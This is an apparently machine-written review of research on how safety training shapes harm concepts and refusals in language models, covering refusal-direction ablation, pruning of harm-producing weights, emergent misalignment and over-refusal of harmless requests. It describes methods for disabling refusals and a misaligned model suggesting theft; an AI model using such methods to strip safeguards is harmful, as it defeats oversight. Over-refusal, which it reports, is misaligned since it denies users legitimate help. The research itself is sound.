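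Another group of features represents an assistant warning its user. These features would be useful here, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that heavy training towards a standard refusal caused this suppression. If they are right, this is a small example of how training towards a stock reply can keep a model from warning users about a specific danger, even when it has the relevant information.

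The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal features became much less active and Claude wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because the intervention didn't apply to the words of its own reply. When they suppressed the features for harmful requests, Claude no longer refused at once, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. When they suppressed the features for a human talking to an assistant, Claude immediately warned against mixing the two chemicals.

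The safety announcement is most relevant to whether fine-tuning merges different harms. Without the general feature, the specific knowledge still shaped the answer. In this case, at least, the general feature had been added to the specific one without replacing it.

### Many inputs to one idea of a harmful request

Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern beyond the one prompt when they estimated connections between features across all prompts. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail, among others, fed into a general feature for harmful requests. Specific features like these responded mostly to the kind of text used in pretraining. The general features responded to many kinds of harm, typically when a human in a chat asked for something inappropriate.

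They also found that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Based on this, they suggest that the model learns about many distinct harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into a new, more general concept of a harmful request. This would be a clear case of tuning creating a shared signal while leaving the separate concepts in place.

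The evidence for this history is only suggestive. Lindsey and colleagues looked at which text activates the features and inferred from that when they formed, without measuring the same connections in the base model. A general feature that responds mainly in chats could have existed in some form before tuning, since pretraining data can contain conversations too. The shortage of refusal features in the pretraining dictionaries is also hard to interpret, because refusals are rare in ordinary text. A dictionary trained on that text has little opportunity to learn refusal features, even if the model has them. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their examples are cases where the method worked, and that it often doesn't.

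They leave open how far different harms merge on the way to a refusal. They picture a funnel, with many specific harms at the wide end and a few refusal templates at the narrow end, and ask how wide its bottleneck is. The bottleneck might be a single choice between refusing and answering, or a space with several dimensions, in which a politically charged request and a request for a weapon lead to refusal for different reasons.

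One of their results suggests that refusal depends on more than a single yes-or-no signal. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals, and these fell into several groups by meaning. But the grouping was weak, and features with different meanings could still all make the same apology more likely.

### Refusals before tuning

Base models already refuse some openly harmful requests, because a refusal is sometimes the likely continuation of a conversation with an assistant. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat version can also increase or remove refusals in the base version, so part of the shared refusal output seems to predate tuning.

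Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data may explain why base models refuse some requests. LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, also refuses some requests, but its refusals are blunter, often claims of ignorance, and ablating the refusal direction doesn't remove them. But LLaMA 1 is a weaker model in general, which could also explain the difference.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide more recent figures for base models, along with a comparison of three ways to tune them. Starting from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, they used these methods:

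- Supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless Alpaca prompts and 4,000 BeaverTails prompts.
- The same kind of fine-tuning, with written reasoning before each answer that explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- A form of preference tuning called ORPO.

The table gives two rates for each model, separated by a slash. The first is the share of 420 harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely. Most of these prompts were disguised by role play, simple codes or other tricks. The second is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. These prompts resemble harmful ones.

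| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Before any tuning by Nguyen and colleagues, the base Qwen model refused 17.2% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while base Gemma refused almost none. The rate of unsafe answers is a less useful measure of refusal in base models, because a model that can't decode a scrambled request, or that rambles, also fails to give an unsafe answer.

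### Does the training method change the result?

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Every training method moved this direction away from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for instance, the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.72.

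Training with reasoning also changed where the refusal direction appeared in the network. In Llama and Qwen, after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers and weakened in the layers after them. After training with reasoning, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces a different kind of refusal mechanism.

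Part of the difference may be timing. A model that begins every answer by reasoning doesn't need to prepare a refusal by the end of the prompt, since it can decide later. We would therefore expect a weaker or more gradual signal in the prompt, even if the eventual decision used the same mechanism.

The comparison with ORPO is also less controlled than the one between the two kinds of fine-tuning. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it a different set of 11,179 examples built from BeaverTails. ORPO's lower rate of unsafe answers could come from the training method, the larger number of safety examples, or both.

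Adding reasoning to the answers used in supervised fine-tuning cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 36.0% to 0.8%, and Qwen's from 62.4% to 24.0%. So how often a tuned model refuses such requests depends on the responses it learns to write as well as the harms listed in its training data. But we can't tell from these results whether reasoning keeps hatred, fraud and malware further apart inside the model, because the refusal directions pool all kinds of harm.

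### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

Even if a study with perfectly matched prompts found harms to be more alike in a tuned model than in its base model, it wouldn't show that safety data caused the change. Tuning also teaches the model the chat format, how to follow instructions and which styles of answer people prefer, and any of these could rearrange its activations. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, where the largest shift occurred, combined safety examples with many other kinds of data.

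To separate the two effects, researchers need a version of the model that received the instruction data without the safety data. If $s$ is the average cosine between harm directions, the change from base to tuned splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{instructions only}} - s_{\text{base}})}_{\text{instruction tuning}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{instructions only}})}_{\text{safety data}}$$

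As a hypothetical example, $s$ could be 0.30 in the base model, 0.45 after instruction tuning alone and 0.50 after tuning with both instruction and safety data. Researchers who compared only the base and final models would find a rise of 0.20 and might attribute all of it to safety training, even though the safety data added only 0.05.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of safety data in pretraining. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten with an explanation of the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, a special marker on harmful text. All the models then went through the same instruction and safety tuning.

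Probes separated safe from harmful web text more cleanly in models that started receiving safety data earlier in pretraining, both before and after tuning. The effect was slight without the special marker and clearer with it. Models that started earlier also received more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be separated. Because the probes classified text only as safe or harmful, they don't show whether different harms merge into one category. They do show that safety data in pretraining can change how a model represents harm, so a "base model" isn't always free of safety training.

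### An experiment that would isolate safety data

The same approach would work for merging. Researchers could take one base model and train several versions on identical instruction data, each with a different addition of the same size:

| Version | Added examples |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | harmless questions on the same topics as the harmful prompts, with ordinary answers |
| Stock refusals | harmful prompts from several categories, all with the same apology |
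| Specific refusals | the same harmful prompts, with answers that explain the particular harm |
| Arbitrary refusals | harmless questions about, say, chess, gardening and sailing, all with the same apology |

If the harms became more alike in the model trained with stock refusals than in the one trained on instructions only, the safety data would be the likely cause. Comparing the stock-refusal model with one trained with specific refusals would then show whether the harms merged because of the harmful prompts or because those prompts all got the same answer.

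The arbitrary refusals test whether merging is specific to harm. If chess, gardening and sailing also grew more alike once the model had learned to refuse questions about them, merging would be a general effect of training one response to many inputs. If they stayed as separate as before while the harms grew more alike, the model would presumably be building on something the harms already had in common.

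Each version of the model should be trained several times, because small differences between runs can look like effects of the data. Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their tuned Gemma models twice under the same conditions, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Retraining a model from the same base would probably introduce more variation.

The measurements would need the precautions described earlier, such as using matched harmless prompts, comparing lengths as well as angles, and testing probes for the type of harm on new wording.

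Olmo 3 would be a practical choice for this experiment because its data and checkpoints are published. Researchers could also leave one category, such as privacy, out of the safety data. If privacy still moved towards the other harms, training on privacy refusals couldn't be the cause. Researchers could then check whether the model had also become more likely to refuse privacy violations.

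## Whether protection against one harm extends to others

The main benefit of a signal shared across harms would be that training on some harms also protects against others. For example, a model might become more likely to refuse privacy violations without having trained on any. This would help developers because they can't list every harmful request in advance, and good training examples are expensive.

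A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model refuses when a score $s = w \cdot x$ passes a threshold, where $x$ is the activation for a request and $w$ is a set of weights. One step of training on a malware request with activation $x_m$ changes $w$ to $w + \eta x_m$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The score for a privacy request with activation $x_p$ then changes by

$$\Delta s = \eta\,(x_m \cdot x_p)$$

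If the activations for the two requests have the same length, the change for the privacy request equals the change for the malware request multiplied by the cosine between the activations. With a cosine of 0.8, the privacy request gets 80% of the push towards refusal, and with a cosine of 0 it gets none.

The push toward refusal also affects harmless requests that resemble requests for malware, so broad protection may come with over-refusal. Conversely, training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request would weaken its protection against every kind that produces similar activations.

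### Removing the weights that produce harmful text

Orgad and colleagues examined whether different harms depend on the same weights in a model. They searched for weights that a tuned model needs to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary work, then pruned them by setting them to zero.

They began by disabling the model's refusals and collecting its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. They then gave each weight $W$ a score:

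$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

$L$ measures how improbable the model finds the harmful answer, and setting $W$ to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(W)$. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise $L$ by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful text. Weights with positive scores make it less likely, and pruning them made the models more harmful.

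Many of the weights that help produce harmful text also help produce any fluent answer. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, and took the most important ones off the pruning list. The weights left on the list made up about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 out of 8 billion.

Pruning these weights cut Llama-3.1-8B's average score on AdvBench from 0.55 to 0.04 under a mild attack on its refusals, with little loss on most tests of general ability. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for how much useful help they gave with the harmful request. The choice of weights mattered, since pruning random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network did almost nothing.

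Some abilities cannot be pruned without damaging others. When the researchers tried to prune the weights for answering trivia questions, the models lost their ability to produce harmful text at about the same rate as their factual knowledge.

Pruning had a weaker effect when the models were tested on new requests with refusal disabled. Llama's average score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights still scored 0.46 after pruning. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored part of the lost ability. Pruning evidently damages the models' usual way of producing harmful text but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

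### From malware to hate speech

To test whether a model uses the same weights for different harms, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category of harm and measured the effect on another. Some requests belong to two categories. For example, malware that steals personal data is also a privacy violation. They removed such requests from both categories, checked the results by hand and tested only pairs of categories that still had at least 50 requests for choosing weights.

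In all three models, one Llama and two Qwen, pruning the weights chosen from one category of harmful requests substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category tested. For instance, pruning the weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

The lists of pruned weights overlapped too. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was consistently higher between the lists for two harms than between the lists for a harm and for trivia questions, where it was close to zero.

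This is good causal evidence that different harms share a mechanism for producing text, but it is less clear what the mechanism does. All the harmful answers came from models with their refusals disabled, and many were guides to something the model would normally decline to explain. Answers to trivia questions are very different, so they are a weak control. A better control would compare long, harmless answers on unrelated subjects, such as baking bread and repairing bicycles. If the weights that matter for these answers overlapped as much as those for malware and hate speech, the overlap would be weak evidence of a mechanism specific to harm. Excluding the weights that matter for Alpaca answers partly addresses this concern, because those answers also need the general skills of explaining and giving instructions.

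A test on harmless financial questions suggests that the shared weights are tied to subjects the model has learned to refuse. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of these questions, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one began 73.0% of its replies with an apology, up from none. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training covers some financial requests, such as strategies for insider trading, and that legitimate advice depends on some of the same weights. Their standard tests of general ability missed this side effect.

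### Did safety training create the shared mechanism?

Orgad and colleagues use the term "mechanistic compression" for this arrangement, in which a small set of weights, largely separate from those used for ordinary tasks, supports many kinds of harmful text. They attribute the compression to safety training.

Their main evidence is how much pruning can reduce harmfulness without doing much damage. The table shows the largest reduction they achieved at each stage of Olmo 3's training without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than five percentage points. In the first column of figures, the model could still refuse. For the second, which covers only the tuned versions, the researchers also disabled refusal.

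| Stage of Olmo 3 | Reduction when the model could still refuse | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 37% | |
| Training on specific skills | 46% | |
| Training on long documents | 70% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Harmful text became easier to separate from ordinary work as training went on, and much of the change came before the chat model's safety training. The second column is more informative about the tuned stages. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to have worked largely by making the model refuse more. After preference optimisation, pruning also damaged the model's ability to produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues say it would take a more controlled experiment to show whether preference optimisation itself caused this.

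The difference between stages in the second column depends on how much accuracy the researchers allowed the model to lose. When they capped the loss at 10% of the model's original accuracy, a slightly stricter limit of about 4.4 points, the reductions for the three tuned stages were 29%, 37% and 29%. With a cap of 20%, the reductions were 40%, 94% and 96%. Preference optimisation therefore has a clear advantage only when the limit is loose enough to allow a more damaging setting.

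Other model families give mixed support. When the models could still refuse, the reduction within five points was 48% for base Llama and 92% for tuned Llama. For the two Qwen models, it was 93% to 94% before tuning and 94% to 96% after. The base Qwen models also refused a substantial share of harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data included safety examples. For a Mistral model, the reduction rose from 18% to 66% after instruction tuning without explicit safety training, but it was only 12% with refusal disabled.

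All these figures measure how well harmful text separates from ordinary work, not how much the weights for different harms overlap. Orgad and colleagues ran the cross-category tests only on tuned models, so a base model might already use the same weights for malware and hate speech, mixed in with the weights for ordinary writing. In that case, safety training would have separated harmful text from harmless text without bringing the harms closer together. Comparing the weights for each harm in a base model and its tuned version, before excluding those needed for ordinary work, would help show whether tuning brought the harms together or they already shared weights.

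The set of weights involved in producing harmful text is also compact in number, but less so in location. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by pruning five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the network. For harmful text, they had to prune across half of Llama's layers to match the full effect, and half wasn't enough in either Qwen model.

### Producing harm and recognising it

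A model could have one mechanism for producing harmful text and still have separate concepts of different harms, such as forgery and libel.

Orgad and colleagues tested this distinction by asking pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. The models usually refused even to explain the harm, so the researchers began the replies for them, with a neutral opening when asking whether a request was harmful and with the first ten tokens of an expected answer when asking why.

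| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanation, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The Qwen figures are for the model with 14 billion weights. After losing much of their ability to produce harmful answers, both models could still recognise harmful requests and explain most of what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved, which is fair for harmful requests. But Llama became much worse at recognising harmless requests, and classified nearly a third of them as harmful. This fits with the finding that it also became less likely to give financial advice.

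The weights for producing harmful text, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were also largely different, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. For two lists of equal length, an index of 0.033 would mean that about 6% of the weights on each list are also on the other. That overlap is small but far more than chance, since two random lists of 40,000 weights from a model with 8 billion would usually share none.

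The pruning study therefore supports a shared mechanism for producing harmful text much better than it supports a single concept of harm. A single concept would also be hard to reconcile with the results from Maruyama and Pace, whose directions for seven harms stayed distinct throughout the training of Olmo 3.

### When harmful training spreads

The opening calculation predicts that harmful training spreads between subjects in the same way as protection. Researchers have found something similar, which they call emergent misalignment: a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area can begin giving harmful answers to ordinary questions about unrelated things. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a user told a model trained on bad medical advice that she had had enough of her husband, and it suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

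One proposed explanation is compression, meaning that harmful answers on many subjects depend on the same weights. If so, training a model to give harmful medical answers would also make it more likely to give harmful answers about marriage, and removing those weights before the training should prevent this spread.

To test this, they used collections of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each subject, the experiment went as follows:

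1. Fine-tune a model on 5,000 bad answers.
2. Have it answer 1,000 further questions, and find the weights that contribute most to those answers but matter little for ordinary work.
3. Go back to the original model and prune those weights.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 bad answers and ask it eight open-ended questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and outside the subject of the training data. A reckless investment tip from a model trained on financial advice wouldn't count.

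Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while pruning random weights didn't. In most cases, weights chosen using one subject worked about as well as those chosen using another. For example, pruning the weights for bad medical advice also reduced the misalignment caused by training on bad financial advice. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour just as well, so a model could give terrible medical advice without becoming harmful in general.

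This is strong evidence that the effect spreads from one subject to another through shared weights. It also shows that harmful output has more than one mechanism. When Orgad and colleagues instead pruned the weights for complying with harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Helping a user who asks for malware and giving bad advice to someone who asked for help appear to depend largely on different weights.

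The link to safety training is more speculative. If safety training causes the compression, and compression causes the effects of harmful training to spread, models with less safety training should show less emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

### Rare harms in preference training

Pruning reveals shared weights, but developers mostly want to know whether teaching a model to refuse some harms protects it against others. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), researchers trained an add-on component to make a model refuse, using harmful requests from only one of two collections. The model became safer on other requests too. Training on the collection with the wider variety of harms worked better than training on the narrower one, and training on both worked best. But two collections can cover many of the same harms, so protection that extends from one to the other may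 not extend to a new kind of harm.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) break down their results by category in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose safety training other developers had removed, then retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers using direct preference optimisation. Their test combined AdvBench with two other collections of harmful requests.

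Before retraining, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of requests, depending on the model and collection. After retraining, the rate fell to 16.5% for categories that made up at least 5% of the training prompts and to 29.7% for rarer categories.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a staged curriculum, which presents easier examples first. A pair of safe and unsafe answers counted as easy if the untrained model's own answer to the prompt was closer in meaning to the safe one. They divided the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and added harder pairs gradually within each stage. Ordinary preference optimisation penalises a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. Here, the model produced by each stage became the reference for the next.

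The curriculum used the same set of examples, without adding any for rare harms, and cut the rate of harmful answers in both groups. The table gives average results across the three models.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, staged curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
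| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
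| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All categories of at least 5%** | | **16.5%** | **4.4%** |
| **All categories under 5%** | | **29.7%** | **7.5%** |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rate of harmful answers fell more in the rare categories, by 22.2 percentage points against 12.1 in the common ones. But both rates fell by about the same proportion, roughly three quarters. The common group also contains the prompts that weren't clearly harmful, which have by far the highest rate of harmful answers. Without them, the rate in the common categories fell from about 13.8% to 2.3%, a larger proportional fall than in the rare ones. The curriculum therefore improved protection everywhere, but it didn't close the gap between common and rare harms.

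A lack of training examples can't fully explain that gap. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category, yet the models gave no harmful answers to it. Illegal activity was among the most common, yet under standard training it had a higher rate of harmful answers than adult content, which had less than a tenth as many training prompts. Across the 11 named categories, the rank correlation between a harm's share of the training data and its rate of harmful answers was only about −0.3. Without child sexual abuse, it was about −0.8, so the amount of training probably does matter for most harms.

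Some categories may be harder to protect. Political campaigning and professional advice include many requests that aren't obviously wrong, and a model may not represent these requests as clearly harmful, which would leave little to connect with refusal. Kumar and colleagues' data could add to this, because they kept a pair only if an automated judge found one answer safe and the other unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The policy doesn't specifically mention fraud, political persuasion or unqualified advice, which may be one reason these categories are rare in the data. Rates for each category before retraining would show how much of the gap already existed.

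The models' earlier safety training also matters, because removing it may leave much of their knowledge of harm intact, as the pruning results suggest. Retraining could then link that knowledge to refusal again, which would probably take fewer examples than teaching a model about a harm for the first time. The results for child sexual abuse might reflect safeguards that survived the removal.

### Measuring transfer directly

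Rare categories still supply some training examples, so these results can't show how well protection extends to a harm that training leaves out altogether. To measure that, researchers could train one version of a model on every category and another on every category but one. Let $h_0$ be the rate of harmful answers in the missing category before safety training, $h_{\text{all}}$ the rate after training on everything, and $h_{\text{out}}$ the rate after training without that category. The share of protection that transfers is

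$$T = \frac{h_0 - h_{\text{out}}}{h_0 - h_{\text{all}}}$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 80% of privacy requests before training, 10% after training on all harms, and 24% after training on all harms except privacy. Then $T$ is 56/70, or 0.8, so training on the other harms alone gives four fifths of the protection that training on all harms gives.

The comparison would need to handle overlapping categories as carefully as Orgad and colleagues did. If requests for malware that steals personal data stayed in the training set, the model would still learn about privacy. Both training sets would also need the same number of harmful examples, because otherwise the model trained without privacy examples might do worse simply because it had less safety training.

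A high value of $T$ would show that protection transfers, but not that the model had merged the harms. The model could learn to refuse anything it recognises as harmful while still representing privacy violations and malware separately. A model that learned to refuse everything would also score highly, so researchers would have to check its answers to harmless requests. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, models refused less than 2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest on average, with or without the curriculum, so better protection didn't lead to widespread refusal of harmless requests.

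### Do safety benchmarks measure one trait?

If refusing harmful requests were a single general tendency, a model that was good at refusing one kind of harm would usually be good at refusing the others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University.

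They borrowed a method from psychology called item response theory, which researchers also use to design school examinations. In its basic form, the probability that model $i$ responds safely to request $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each model has one level of refusal ability, $\theta_i$. Each request has a difficulty, $b_j$, and a number, $a_j$, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model might fail more malware requests than hate speech requests simply because the malware ones are harder, and this formula allows for that. If refusal is one trait, a single $\theta_i$ should predict a model's responses about as well as several would.

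A single trait predicted the responses less accurately than several traits did. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and measured the error in predicting the rest. The best model with one trait had an error score of 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. Giving each of HarmBench's seven subject areas its own trait produced almost the same score, 0.255.

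Copyright accounts for part of this. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends on its memory of the lyric as well as its willingness to refuse. But when the researchers removed the copyright requests, two traits still predicted better than one, with an error score of 0.278 compared with 0.293. This difference was smaller than with copyright included, which suggests that the remaining requests come closer to measuring a single trait.

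Excluding copyright, the subject areas were also strongly correlated, often at about 0.65 to 0.85, so a model's ability in one area accounts for roughly 42% to 72% of the variation in another. A developer who knows that a model refuses cybercrime requests has a fair idea of how it will handle misinformation, but would still need to test both.

These correlations describe differences between models, so they can't show whether any one model has merged its concepts of harm. A developer that invests heavily in safety will probably train its models on many harms at once. Its models would then do well in every area even if a separate mechanism handled each harm. Correlations can also be low for reasons unrelated to a model's concepts, such as when one developer permits a kind of request that another prohibits.

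Stewart and colleagues found some signs that models from different developers differ. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 requests. Matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests reduced that number to one. The groups contained only 21 and 11 models, and models from the same developer often share training data, so the samples are far from independent. Still, two models with the same overall safety score can evidently protect against different things, and the form of a request may matter about as much as the kind of harm.

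## Refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Training a model to avoid many harms can also make it over-refuse, meaning that it declines harmless requests. For example, it might decline to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program but shares most of its words with "How do I kill a person?" A model with only a general "avoid" signal might make this mistake because it can't tell the two questions apart, but a model with a separate concept for each harm could also make it for other reasons.

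Researchers first measured over-refusal with pairs of this kind, such as those in XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024). OR-Bench (Cui et al.) followed with 80,000 synthetic prompts. Small models can do badly on such tests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a Llama model with one billion parameters that refused to answer "How can I smash my exam next week?"

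### How often current models over-refuse

The largest commercial models now rarely make this mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, using both clearly harmful requests and harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The table gives results for each model alone and with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai.

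| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, alone | With instructions | Harmless requests refused, alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

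People who use these models may see many more refusals than the table suggests, because Anthropic tested the models without the extra safeguards it adds in production. When Fable 5 came out, those safeguards often passed requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent test suite, and that another tester saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology. The current model also has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Blocks from an outside classifier hinder biologists, but they are little evidence of how the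 chat model itself represents harm.

### Three possible causes

Suppose a model gives every request a refusal score and declines those that score above 4. The question about the Python process could score above 4 in at least three ways.

If a model has a merged harm concept, it has one signal for anything that resembles harm. Unlike a concept of violence, this signal doesn't require a victim, so a question about killing a person and a question about killing a Python process might get the same score, and no threshold could then separate them.

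If the refusal threshold is too low, the model wrongly refuses the Python question even though it ranks the two requests correctly. The murder question scores 9 and the Python question 5, so raising the threshold to 7 would fix the mistake, and the model would still refuse the murder question.

If the cause is a misleading cue, the word "kill" activates a specific concept of violence, and the Python question scores 7. A politely worded request for help with fraud might score 6. Raising the threshold enough to allow the Python question would also allow the fraud request, so it is better to correct the link between "kill" and violence.

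| Cause | What we would expect inside the model | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged harm concept | wrongly refused requests look like harmful ones, whatever their subject | teaching the model the missing distinctions |
| Low threshold | wrongly refused requests lie between ordinary and harmful ones on a common scale | raising the threshold |
| Misleading cue | wrongly refused requests activate different harm concepts, depending on their wording | correcting each association |

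A misleading cue of this kind is only possible if the model still has separate harm concepts, so evidence for it is evidence against merging. A cue might also trigger refusal without involving any concept of harm. For example, if many harmful training prompts begin "Write a step-by-step guide to", a model might learn to refuse in response to that phrase. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts and calls the remaining wording a refusal trigger. Harmless requests that a model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than harmless requests it answered. Refusals triggered this way would fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can refuse a request without classifying it as harmful.

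There is good evidence that the threshold matters. In all four rows of the Claude table, adding instructions made the model safer on harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the instructions can't have merged or separated concepts the model had learned. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training, where strengthening a model's refusal of toxic prompts can also make it refuse prompts that only look toxic. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as high risk.

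But changing the refusal threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Fable 5 was at least as safe as Sonnet 5 on harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, with and without the instructions. Astra improved on its predecessors in both respects. These models must therefore also differ in how well they distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

Over-refusals can also cluster by subject. Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, refused 0.23% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's observation that these were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Misleading cues would explain this if the model strongly associates certain technical terms with harm. A single low threshold for refusal would also explain it if harmless questions on these subjects are closer to harmful ones. Researchers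 have to look at the model's activations to distinguish these causes.

### Refusing to translate a sentence

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. They placed harmless, sensitive and harmful texts inside five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), rephrasing, decoding a cipher, and answering questions using a supplied document. In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a question about making chlorine gas at home. They counted a refusal as a mistake because they considered translation harmless, whatever the text. They didn't treat rephrasing as harmless, since a more persuasive version of a harmful text could do harm.

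Researchers computed one direction from the average activation for refused harmful requests and another from the average for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused (over-refusals). In both cases, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts that the model answered. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. The direction for harmful requests was much the same across tasks, but the over-refusal direction varied with the task. Capturing 80% of the variance in activations also took more dimensions for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

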